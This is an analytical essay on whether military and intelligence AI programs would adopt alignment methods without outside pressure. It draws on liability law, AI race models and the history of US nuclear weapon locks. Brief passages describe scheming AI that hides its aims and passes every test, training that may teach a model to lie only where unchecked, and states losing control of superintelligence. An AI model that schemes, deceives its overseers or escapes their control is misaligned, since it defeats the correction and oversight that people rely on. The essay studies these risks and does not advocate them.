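# Would military and intelligence AI programs adopt alignment methods without outside pressure?

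## The question and how the cases are judged

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its principals (the people or institutions it acts for) intend, and accept correction when it goes wrong. Companies that sell AI do much of the practical work. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also run AI systems, for jobs that range from filling out travel forms to analysing targets, but they answer to few of the outsiders who can penalise a careless company. The question is whether they would adopt alignment methods without that outside pressure. It applies to any state program, meaning any AI effort that armed forces or an intelligence agency build, adapt or run, even if they buy the model.

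### Alignment methods

Alignment methods are training, testing and monitoring meant to make an AI system pursue the aims of the people it acts for and accept correction. In training, people might mark the better of two chatbot answers, over many pairs. A second program learns to predict their marks, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. In testing, a team might spend a week trying to get a targeting assistant to recommend a strike on a protected site, and hold the system back if they succeed. In monitoring, software might read the log of a fielded system's decisions and alert an officer when they drift from the task.

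Military writers already discuss such techniques. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose a set of gates that an AI-enabled combat system should pass before deployment. The first is alignment, which they define as consistency with the "intended goals, ethical constraints, and rules of engagement" of human commanders. A separate gate covers evidence that the system performs reliably. Browne works for the US Air Force and Bailey for the National Intelligence University, so the idea has at least reached people inside military and intelligence institutions. But the gates are still only a proposal, and they cover narrow systems such as target recognisers and route planners rather than general-purpose models.

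### Customers, insurers and courts

Companies have commercial reasons to use alignment methods. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, businesses will not adopt technology they cannot trust, and alignment techniques contributed to the ChatGPT boom by making models more steerable and therefore more useful. Insurers can add pressure by charging careless developers more, requiring particular safety practices, or refusing cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how companies improve their governance to get lower premiums. The threat of court-ordered damages makes insurance worth buying. In November 2025, seven families sued AI developers, alleging that their chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). In practice,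 however, these pressures are limited. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance will probably not work without liability behind it, and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's new AI safety law caps financial penalties at $1 million. Trout (2025), who works for an AI underwriting company, sees large potential in insurance for the most advanced AI developers but thinks governments would have to mandate it (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). According to an essay in Lawfare, the most advanced developers still underinvest in safety. Commercial AI is therefore a modest standard for judging state programs.

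A state program avoids most of even this pressure. The US government generally bears its own risk of loss instead of buying insurance. GAO's *Wrap-Up Insurance for the Capitol Visitor Center* (2002), a legal opinion from the congressional audit office, explains that the government's resources are so large that it saves money by not paying for a private insurer's costs and profit. This rule is a policy, not a statute, and agencies can obtain exceptions, but usually no insurer inspects a federal weapons program to set a premium.

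Legal immunity removes much of the pressure that courts could put on these programs. A person can sue the US government only where Congress has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims, but the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines Request to Revisit Precedent Barring Military Cadet's Sexual Assault* (2021) lists exceptions, including claims that arise from wartime combatant activities and from discretionary policy decisions. In *Feres v. United States*, the Supreme Court also barred service members from recovering under the Act for injuries incident to their service, and it rejected a claim that a military surgeon had left a towel in a soldier's stomach. A soldier hurt by a badly tested AI system would face the same rule, and a civilian hurt by it in combat would face the exception for combatant activities.

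Government contractors have less legal protection than the state itself. In April 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, a suit by a former soldier against a contractor whose employee had carried out a suicide bombing on a US base in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) explains that a contractor keeps its protection for conduct the government directed but loses it where it breached the government's instructions. A company that sells AI to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has some legal reason to care how its product behaves, except where the Pentagon ordered the behaviour.

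The people an army defends cannot switch to another provider if they think it careless, because no rival supplies the same service. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that armed forces lack the direct feedback on performance that firms get from a market. Secrecy reduces outside pressure further, because people cannot sue over, insure against or protest failures they never hear about.

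Unprompted adoption means adoption without pressure from customers, insurers or courts. A general, a minister or a legislature may still have insisted on a measure, and judging any case fairly requires identifying which of them did.

### Three things a commander may want

People often use "safe" for three different properties of a military system, and a commander may want any of them. The first is reliability, the engineers' term for performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. The second is obedience to the commander, which consists of steerability (how far developers and users can shape the system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives) and controllability (how far operators can monitor the system and correct it when needed). Both terms appear in the standard that a US presidential memorandum set for national-security AI in June 2026. The third is safety for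 everyone else, including civilians, allies and neutral countries.

A system can work and obey its operators but still be unsafe for others. Suppose an intelligence agency has a model that writes convincing forged news reports in a foreign language. The model writes them only on order and stops when told to. The agency has no complaint, but the public reading the forgeries can no longer tell which reports of an epidemic or an election are true.

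Alignment methods most directly affect obedience, though testing also helps with reliability. They protect everyone else only as much as the principals want, since a model perfectly aligned with an agency will also carry out the agency's harmful orders. Evidence that armed forces want obedient machines is therefore no evidence that outsiders will be safe from them. The adopter can suffer too, as in Scharre's example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed the gas partly out of fear of French work on it, and it added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

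### The argument on each side

The case that militaries would adopt alignment methods without outside pressure is that commanders already need their orders carried out. Armed forces drill, promote and punish people so that an order produces the ordered action, and a machine that pursues some other aim is as useless to a commander as a unit that ignores him, and possibly more dangerous. Scharre, who is otherwise worried about military AI, grants that armed forces want trusted systems and effective control over their own forces. He adds that they often build equipment to withstand harsher conditions than commercial products do, even if this makes it larger, heavier or harder to use. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said that the limits of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, were a reason why the Pentagon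 was not using them to power autonomous weapons in early 2026. His account fits the argument but is limited evidence for it. An army that rejects a tool because it performs badly has shown that it cares about reliability, but it has not yet had to give up something that works in order to keep control.

The case against voluntary adoption starts with speed. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes "restrained" AI, which its operators deliberately slow down so that people can follow its actions, from "unrestrained" AI, and warns that relying on the restrained kind may be dangerous against an enemy who uses the other. Models of technology races formalize the same worry. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official saying that the department was "moving at wartime speed" when it added new chatbots to its internal platform in August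 2026. Secrecy makes it easier to rush, because a program that can classify its failures can also put off fixing them. Careful methods also reduce readiness, the ability of a force to act at once when ordered, because each extra test delays a system and each extra approval adds a step between the order and the act.

Scharre's account of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, is the most concrete evidence for this side. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition called vortex ring state, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people, and the Pentagon carried on with the aircraft. Armed forces accept a good deal of accidental death; accidents accounted for nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between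 2006 and 2020. But Scharre does not think that anyone at the Pentagon foresaw the Osprey crashes and judged them acceptable. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, and institutions under pressure can convince themselves that it is lower than it is. This is a problem for the argument from command, because a need for reliable machines leads to careful testing only if the people in charge recognise that need.

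CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) goes further and predicts that the American national security establishment will "lose control of what it creates" a number of times. It bases this prediction on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, but concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear forces have faced the conflict between readiness and restraint longer than anyone else. A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, describes how political leaders required American commanders to be able to strike a vast range of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, every day of the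 year. He concludes that it was impossible for the commanders to meet both the "always" and the "never" requirements.

Both halves serve deterrence. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that a threat persuades an enemy only if he will be punished for crossing the line and will not be punished otherwise. An arsenal that might go off by itself therefore gives him no reason to hold back.

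A measure that serves one goal can harm the other. Suppose a force of 400 missiles fits every warhead with a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code, and one lock in a hundred jams. The locks make the weapons much harder for a thief or rogue officer to use, but about four missiles will also fail when a lawful order comes. Some measures serve both goals. A thorough test, for example, can find both a weapon that will not fire and one that might fire by accident. Armed forces can be expected to like such measures best.

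AI systems raise the same problem. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one that resembles them, and a monitor that halts a drone when its behaviour looks odd will sometimes halt one that has found a clever route. Browne and Bailey accept that heavy constraints may make a system less effective, but they still favour caution. Reliability is also hard to define here. Borning (1987), writing about the computers in nuclear command systems, noted that it has to mean more than keeping a system running. The most serious failure for a warning computer is to report an attack that is not happening, and it can do that without ever crashing.

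### Models that states buy

A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) built wholly by a state is still largely hypothetical. The best-documented programs adapt commercial products. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, announced in December 2025, launched with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 officials announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model had joined it, as Vincent reported. Both additions are custom variants of the commercial models, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*, which reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff actively use the platform. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to train military versions on material such as surveillance reports, which earlier models could read but not learn from.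 These versions would still start from a company's model. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, writes in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

A bought model arrives with whatever alignment training its maker gave it, some of it under pressure from customers and courts, and the armed forces receive that training whether or not they would have paid for it. Its presence in a military chatbot therefore does not show unprompted adoption. Much better evidence is what the state adds to the model, keeps when it retrains it, or asks the maker to remove. Armed forces have a longer record of specifying technology themselves with older systems such as nuclear weapons,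 submarines and missile defences. The comparison is imperfect because these systems have no aims of their own, but they show what the same kinds of institution did when control meant giving something else up.

### Four questions for every case

The cases differ widely in technology and period, so each one faces the same four questions:

1. Who asked for the measure?
2. What did it cost in readiness?
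3. Did the adopter bear the harm of failure?
4. Could anyone check that the measure was really in use?

It matters who demanded a safeguard, because a state is not a single actor. If a weapon's operators requested it, the case directly supports the argument from command. If a president or legislature imposed it on reluctant operators, the case supports the weaker claim that someone within the state will want control and have the power to insist on it.

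Adopting a method is better evidence of conviction when the method is slow or expensive, because almost any organisation will accept a free improvement. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system with safety-critical functions may need thousands of simulated sorties before its testers have statistical confidence in it. A force that accepts that delay and expense without outside pressure gives much stronger evidence than one that adopts a checklist.

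The incentive to prevent harm depends partly on who would suffer it. In his work on companies, Trout finds that insurers have less to contribute when a product injures its own users, because market forces already push the maker towards care, and more when a catastrophe harms outsiders. Armed forces likewise have their own incentive to prevent crashes that kill their crews, though the Osprey shows that this incentive can fail. It is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians, and the insurers and courts that might make up for this in the commercial world are mostly absent.

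Verification matters because crews can work around a safeguard even when they have been ordered to adopt it. Nguyen likewise considers the new American standard for military AI only as good as the means to verify it. Scharre notes that states are reluctant to share the technical details of how they test their systems. An inspector or a legislative committee with security clearance may be able to see what the public and foreign governments cannot, so each answer has to include who could check for compliance and what they could examine.

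## The incentives of a developer without customers or insurers

Even when no customer, insurer or court can punish a state program for carelessness, the people who run it still lose something if their system fails. A simple rule shows when that loss is large enough to make them adopt an alignment method. They adopt it if

*fall in the probability of failure × loss the program itself bears > share of military value the method costs × military value*

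Military value here means what the system is worth to the force when it works. An alignment method can reduce that value by delaying the system, slowing it down or making it refuse lawful orders. The program's own loss includes its dead, wrecked equipment and lost battles, but not harm to foreign civilians, allies or neutral countries.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. Suppose a method cuts the probability of a serious failure from 3% to 1%, the program would lose 100 in a failure, and the method reduces a military value of 500 by 1%. The method lowers the program's expected loss by 2 but reduces military value by 5, so the program declines. Now suppose society as a whole would lose 1,000 in the same failure. The method then lowers society's expected loss by 20, four times the reduction in military value, and society would want the program to adopt it. The program would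 agree only if its own loss in a failure rose above 250.

In commercial AI, liability and insurance can make a developer bear some of the losses it causes others. Rival states might put similar pressure on a state program. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state, and that rivals may therefore threaten to sabotage a dangerous project, for example with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Such threats would give a state more reason to be careful. But the paper also predicts that rivals would threaten a well-controlled project, because its owner might use it to dominate them, so a state could not avoid sabotage just by aligning its system.

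### Useful methods and costly guards

Some alignment methods do not reduce military value. Training a model to follow instructions more closely, for example, also helps an intelligence analyst get the report she asked for. If such a method raised military value by 1%, the program would gain 5 even if the method prevented no failures, and would adopt it at once without outside pressure.

Costly guards against rare failures do not spread in this way, because the program pays for them every time but benefits only when they prevent a disaster. The cost also grows with the value of the system: a guard that costs one per cent of that value costs 50 on a system worth 5,000. A program therefore has less reason to put the guard on its best weapon than on a minor one, unless the loss from a failure grows just as fast.

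Hidden failures weaken even the self-interested case for a safeguard, because managers act on their own estimate of the probability of failure, which may be wrong. When a target recogniser mistakes buses for tanks, testers can see and count the mistakes. But a scheming system, which pursues unintended aims while hiding them from its overseers, could behave well in every test. Suppose that after clean test results, managers put the probability of failure at 0.4% when it is really 3%. A perfect method would then appear to save the program only 0.4. Even a program that bore the whole loss of 1,000 would expect to save only 4, less than the method's cost of 5.

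It is also hard to tell whether a method against scheming has worked. Training that stops a model from lying in tests may have removed its reason to lie or taught it to lie only where nobody checks, and both could produce the same test scores. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) that a state which dislikes risk will invest less in safety research when it is unsure what the research achieves, although they leave this out of their formal model. Competition may make the problem worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that rivals will cut alignment work to the minimum to move faster, and that this widens the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can verify.

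### Racing to build first

The adoption rule treats the cost of a method as fixed, but in a race the cost depends on how close the rival is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
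- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

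Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a benefit of ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. That costs it ε/*n*. Benefit and cost balance when

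*s* = μ / (*en*)

and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses total safety.

For two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the formula gives an equilibrium safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Both teams would do better with total safety, because each would have a 50% chance of winning with no risk of disaster. Each team's expected payoff would then be 0.5, compared with 0.25 in equilibrium. But total safety is not stable. If one team cut its safety level to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1, its chance of winning would rise from 50% to about 60%, and its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. The other team would have the same reason to cut, and neither would gain from cutting further once both had reached 0.5.

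Surprisingly, teams that know more run a greater risk. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
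| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak, because even the winner has then taken few precautions. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With *e* = 1, a team that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. Teams that know neither capability cannot tell whether they are weak or in a close race, so they choose the same, more cautious level every time. When enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information, as the last row shows, but ignorance is still safest.

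Teams in this model cut corners on safety because a rival's victory would hurt them, even though a disaster would hurt the team that causes it as much as any other. A race can therefore undermine the argument from command even if commanders bear the full harm of a failure. However, the model counts every precaution as a handicap, which leaves out methods that improve performance. It also assumes that teams know how safe their own systems are and make their choices in a single round.

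### Luck, laggards and time

Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to two states whose race depends partly on luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is very high, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. When it is very low, cutting corners on safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. Adding luck also makes public knowledge of capabilities safer than secrecy in all but highly decisive races, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

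In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in the missile race and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4. This shows that secrecy can make a state rush, but the number of missiles doesn't measure how carefully either side built them.

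Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then bears only part of the total loss from a disaster, so it gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This adds to the pressure of the race, and both states invest less in safety.

The state that is behind may be the more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if the rivalry is moderate or if it has little hope of winning, but a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy deploys without waiting. In the model, safety improvements can also backfire through risk compensation, the tendency to take bigger risks when each risk seems smaller. In an invented example, an army uses a weak system with a 5% risk of disaster because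 a stronger one carries a 20% risk. An alignment method that halves the stronger system's risk might persuade the army to switch, which would raise the risk to everyone from 5% to 10%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other over time as they choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and if capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms hold back. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This reverses the result about information from the single-round race. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might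 also apply to the United States and China, and if so, military secrecy would be an obstacle to restraint.

### When losing control means losing the race

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state cannot win by neglecting control of superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. In their view, a state would race to build it only if it expected a decisive military advantage, but a system that could overpower the world's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. They add that such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls. They conclude that two rival states should each prefer that neither builds the system, and should race only if they expect the other to do so.

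This argument changes the result of the adoption rule. If losing control is at least as bad as losing the race, the program's own loss rises from 100 to at least 500, the military value. The method in the first example then saves 10 and costs 5, so the program adopts it without outside pressure. However, the argument applies only to systems powerful enough to threaten their owner. It does not apply to a targeting assistant, whose failure may kill civilians or lose a battle but will not overthrow the government.

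Even for superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman give an example that limits their own reply. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a system if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. China's system would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the leaders consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build the system even though they understand the danger. By the same reasoning, an alignment method that halved the 10% risk would be worth using if it caused no delay, but the leaders would skip it if the delay gave China more than about a 5% chance of finishing first.

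The comparison changes if leaders think that losing control is much worse than losing to a rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a model that allows for this and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would do enough harm, both pause. If both think the harm would be low, both race, especially when they are close to parity. In intermediate cases, each state pauses only if it trusts the other, or the state that is ahead pauses while the other keeps racing. These outcomes depend on the danger that leaders perceive, rather than the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived danger is rising and cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls, but polls of the public are poor evidence of what defence officials believe.

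Officials who believe in the danger may still give it too little weight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a future one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race with China is already weakening safety standards for military AI. They doubt the comparison with the nuclear arms race, but leaders who accept it will still act on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that one state's decision to race can persuade its opponent to race too.

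American engineers developed formal risk analysis for nuclear systems in the middle of the Cold War, so an arms race does not have to destroy safety standards. But Khlaaf and Myers West, who recount this history, credit those standards largely to elected representatives, regulators and public deliberation. The standards are therefore poor evidence of what a secret program would do by itself.

The reply also requires leaders to tell a safe system from an unsafe one. The Manhattan Project physicists faced a comparable problem when they built the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone, including the bomb's makers. The team calculated that this was improbable and went ahead with the Trinity test in 1945, although some of them worried until it was over. They took the danger seriously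 because they shared it, and they could use physics to estimate it. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for scheming, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. If a safe system and a scheming one produce the same test results, leaders who fear losing control can only use both or halt both.

### Who decides inside the state

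Safeguards and failures affect political leaders, the armed services and program offices (the teams that manage a system's budget and schedule) differently, but the race models treat each state as a single decision-maker. The services use the system in combat, so they suffer most directly if a safeguard stops it from working. The Joint Chiefs of Staff once objected to locks on nuclear weapons for this reason. Program managers have deadlines to meet, so they feel a month's delay at once, while a failure may come years later, after they have moved to other jobs. The failure may also harm other people, as in the Osprey crash, which killed service members who had not set the aircraft's schedule.

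The adoption rule can therefore lead to different decisions within one government. Consider the guard that cuts the probability of failure from 3% to 1%, and suppose the program office would lose 50 from a failure and 4 from the delay. The guard reduces the office's expected loss from failure by 1, which is less than the loss from the delay, so the office declines it. A president who would have to answer for an accidental war might lose 400 from the same failure. The guard would then reduce the president's expected loss by 8, which is more than its cost of 5, so the president would want it.

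But the president relies on the program office to estimate the risk. If the office reports that the guard would cut the probability of failure only from 1.5% to 0.5%, the guard appears to save 4, and the president also turns it down. Managers under a deadline can underestimate a risk without lying. Leaders can also push programs to put speed first, as the Pentagon did when its January 2026 AI strategy ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment.

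People inside a state may also disagree about whom an AI system should obey. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in control of a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. They compare such a system to soldiers, whom we may want to refuse illegal orders, and conclude that it would need principles that override its operators' instructions. A legislature has good reason to want a system with those principles, but the office that runs it may prefer one that simply follows the office's instructions.

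## Nuclear weapon locks in the United States, 1960 to 1997

In the early 1960s, the White House and a committee of Congress wanted locks called permissive action links, or PALs, on US nuclear weapons. The armed forces that would have to fire the weapons did not want them.

Feaver (2017), who named the always/never dilemma, told the Senate that these coded locks made a weapon inert for anyone who stole it or tried to use it without permission. The code is separate from the order to fire, so a crew needs both proof that the president has authorised a strike and the code that makes the weapon usable. Whoever has the code therefore controls whether the crew can use the weapon it holds.

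PALs are meant to stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. They do little to prevent accidents, because other devices keep a fire or a fall from setting off the weapon. When a B-52 carrying two nuclear bombs crashed in North Carolina in 1961, the impact triggered all but one of these other safety mechanisms in one of the bombs, according to a history of PALs compiled by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin at Columbia University. Because PALs serve obedience rather than reliability, they are a closer parallel to alignment methods than most military safety equipment is.

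### The inspection of 1960

In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe and assigned some of them to allied aircraft and missiles. By law, the United States had to keep custody of these weapons until fighting began. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, suspected that the country was not keeping custody. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, later told a hearing that members had been interested in coded locks since 1960, when the committee asked two weapons scientists, Harold Agnew and John Foster, to look into them.

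Members of the committee inspected NATO bases with Agnew in November and December 1960. On one runway they found an aircraft carrying working nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and a single American sentry, aged 18, armed with a carbine. They asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. The exact details are hazy, according to the account reproduced in the Columbia University history, but the inspectors clearly thought American control inadequate and possibly illegal. According to a summary of the committee's study, now in the National Security Archive, a collection of declassified documents in Washington, the committee considered American custody "fictional" and believed that the allies in practice shared possession of the weapons.

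Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link* reports evidence that Fred Iklé had already thought of a lock in 1957 or 1958 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the Air Force, but he did not pursue it. In a January 1961 memorandum, Agnew proposed putting a coded switch deep inside the weapon, and he took an early version of the switch to a closed hearing of the committee. Two custodians would each know half the code, so neither could unlock the weapon alone.

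Los Alamos and Livermore, which designed nuclear weapons, and Sandia, which engineered their other parts, all worked on the locks. The three laboratories belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited Sandia and Livermore in the spring of 1962 and described their work in a memorandum, also in the National Security Archive. Sandia had a simple lock that would be ready by the autumn for the Jupiter missiles in Europe, but it would only slow down an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart. Livermore wanted a lock that could cope with an ally seizing a weapon, a disturbed person trying to fire one, a saboteur or a thief. That lock would take several years to develop and would fit only new weapons.

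Taylor noted that the scientists had started this work on their own initiative and set their own objectives. They still needed the government to tell them which weapons to protect and who would hold the codes. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) suggests why the scientists might have cared more than the services did. Stevens, who worked on nuclear safety at Sandia for three decades, writes that military officers and Pentagon appointees usually moved on quickly, while Sandia's engineers spent whole careers on nuclear weapons. If a flaw turned up years later, the engineer responsible was probably still there to answer for it.

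### The Joint Chiefs' objection

The Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Marines opposed the locks. So did General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, and General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that ran the bombers and long-range missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the services, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they put readiness first. They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them".

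Their fear was reasonable, because a lock can jam and a code can fail to arrive, but the claim that no device could serve both goals was too strong. According to the Columbia University history, the armed forces eventually accepted PALs because the locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis, they could spread weapons across many sites, where an enemy would find it harder to destroy or capture them all, and still control their use. Commanders may not dare to disperse unlocked weapons, which leaves those weapons ready to fire but less likely to survive an attack.

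Officials also tried to make the locks sound less restrictive. The laboratories first called them "prescribed action links", a name that Stevens's history uses in a section title. The government changed "prescribed" to "permissive", hoping to appease the military.

### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy had more effective leverage than a new name, which was control over the supply of nuclear weapons to the allies. After he read the committee's report, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending the weapons until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive. The halt gave anyone in the armed forces who wanted more weapons in Europe a reason to put up with the locks. The National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that officials told the committee on 1 May 1962 that the president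 had decided to resume shipments.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent him a memorandum on 29 May that set out what a lock might be for. He listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single disturbed person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
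4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first objective at least partly. Meeting the fourth would require weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. The equipment available in 1962 would probably stop a disturbed individual, and he was certain that it would deter unauthorised use by the forces holding the weapons.

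He then gave Kennedy five options, with the dates by which the AEC expected to finish them.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 |
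| IV | Option III plus weapons of US forces committed to NATO, except those on US delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 |
| V | Option IV plus US weapons in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the widest option. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160), dated 6 June 1962, committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. It ordered the AEC to research more advanced locks urgently and called for an extra $23.3 million in the AEC's budget. The order did not cover weapons based in the United States, so it left out most of SAC's force.

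Wiesner also addressed concerns about readiness. He reported general agreement that such simple locks would not make the weapons less reliable, and pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. A weapon would be as ready as before if the American officer guarding it held the code, but if a distant headquarters held it, the weapon would not work unless the code got through. This choice made the locks easier to accept, but it also conceded much of the Joint Chiefs' point, because the option that kept the weapons fully ready gave the president hardly any extra control over the officers guarding them.

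The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy supported Kennedy's decision. But at a hearing with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, even the committee worried that the government might put locks on every weapon system before anyone had experience using them. The Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry could fire, never received a lock because the locks were too heavy for it.

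### Allies or American commanders

The original worry behind PALs was weapons in allied hands, according to the Columbia University history, although many people believe that the locks began as a guard against rogue American officers. Most of the documents support the history's account. The committee acted after seeing foreign pilots in armed aircraft, and the first two dangers on Livermore's list were an ally seizing a weapon and a disturbed individual. A task force under Partridge found that weapons under American control had adequate safeguards and recommended steps against the seizure of those assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II* (2020), which reprints a commentary by the National Security Archive. But Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on the security of the weapons,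 so its finding about the American ones carries limited weight.

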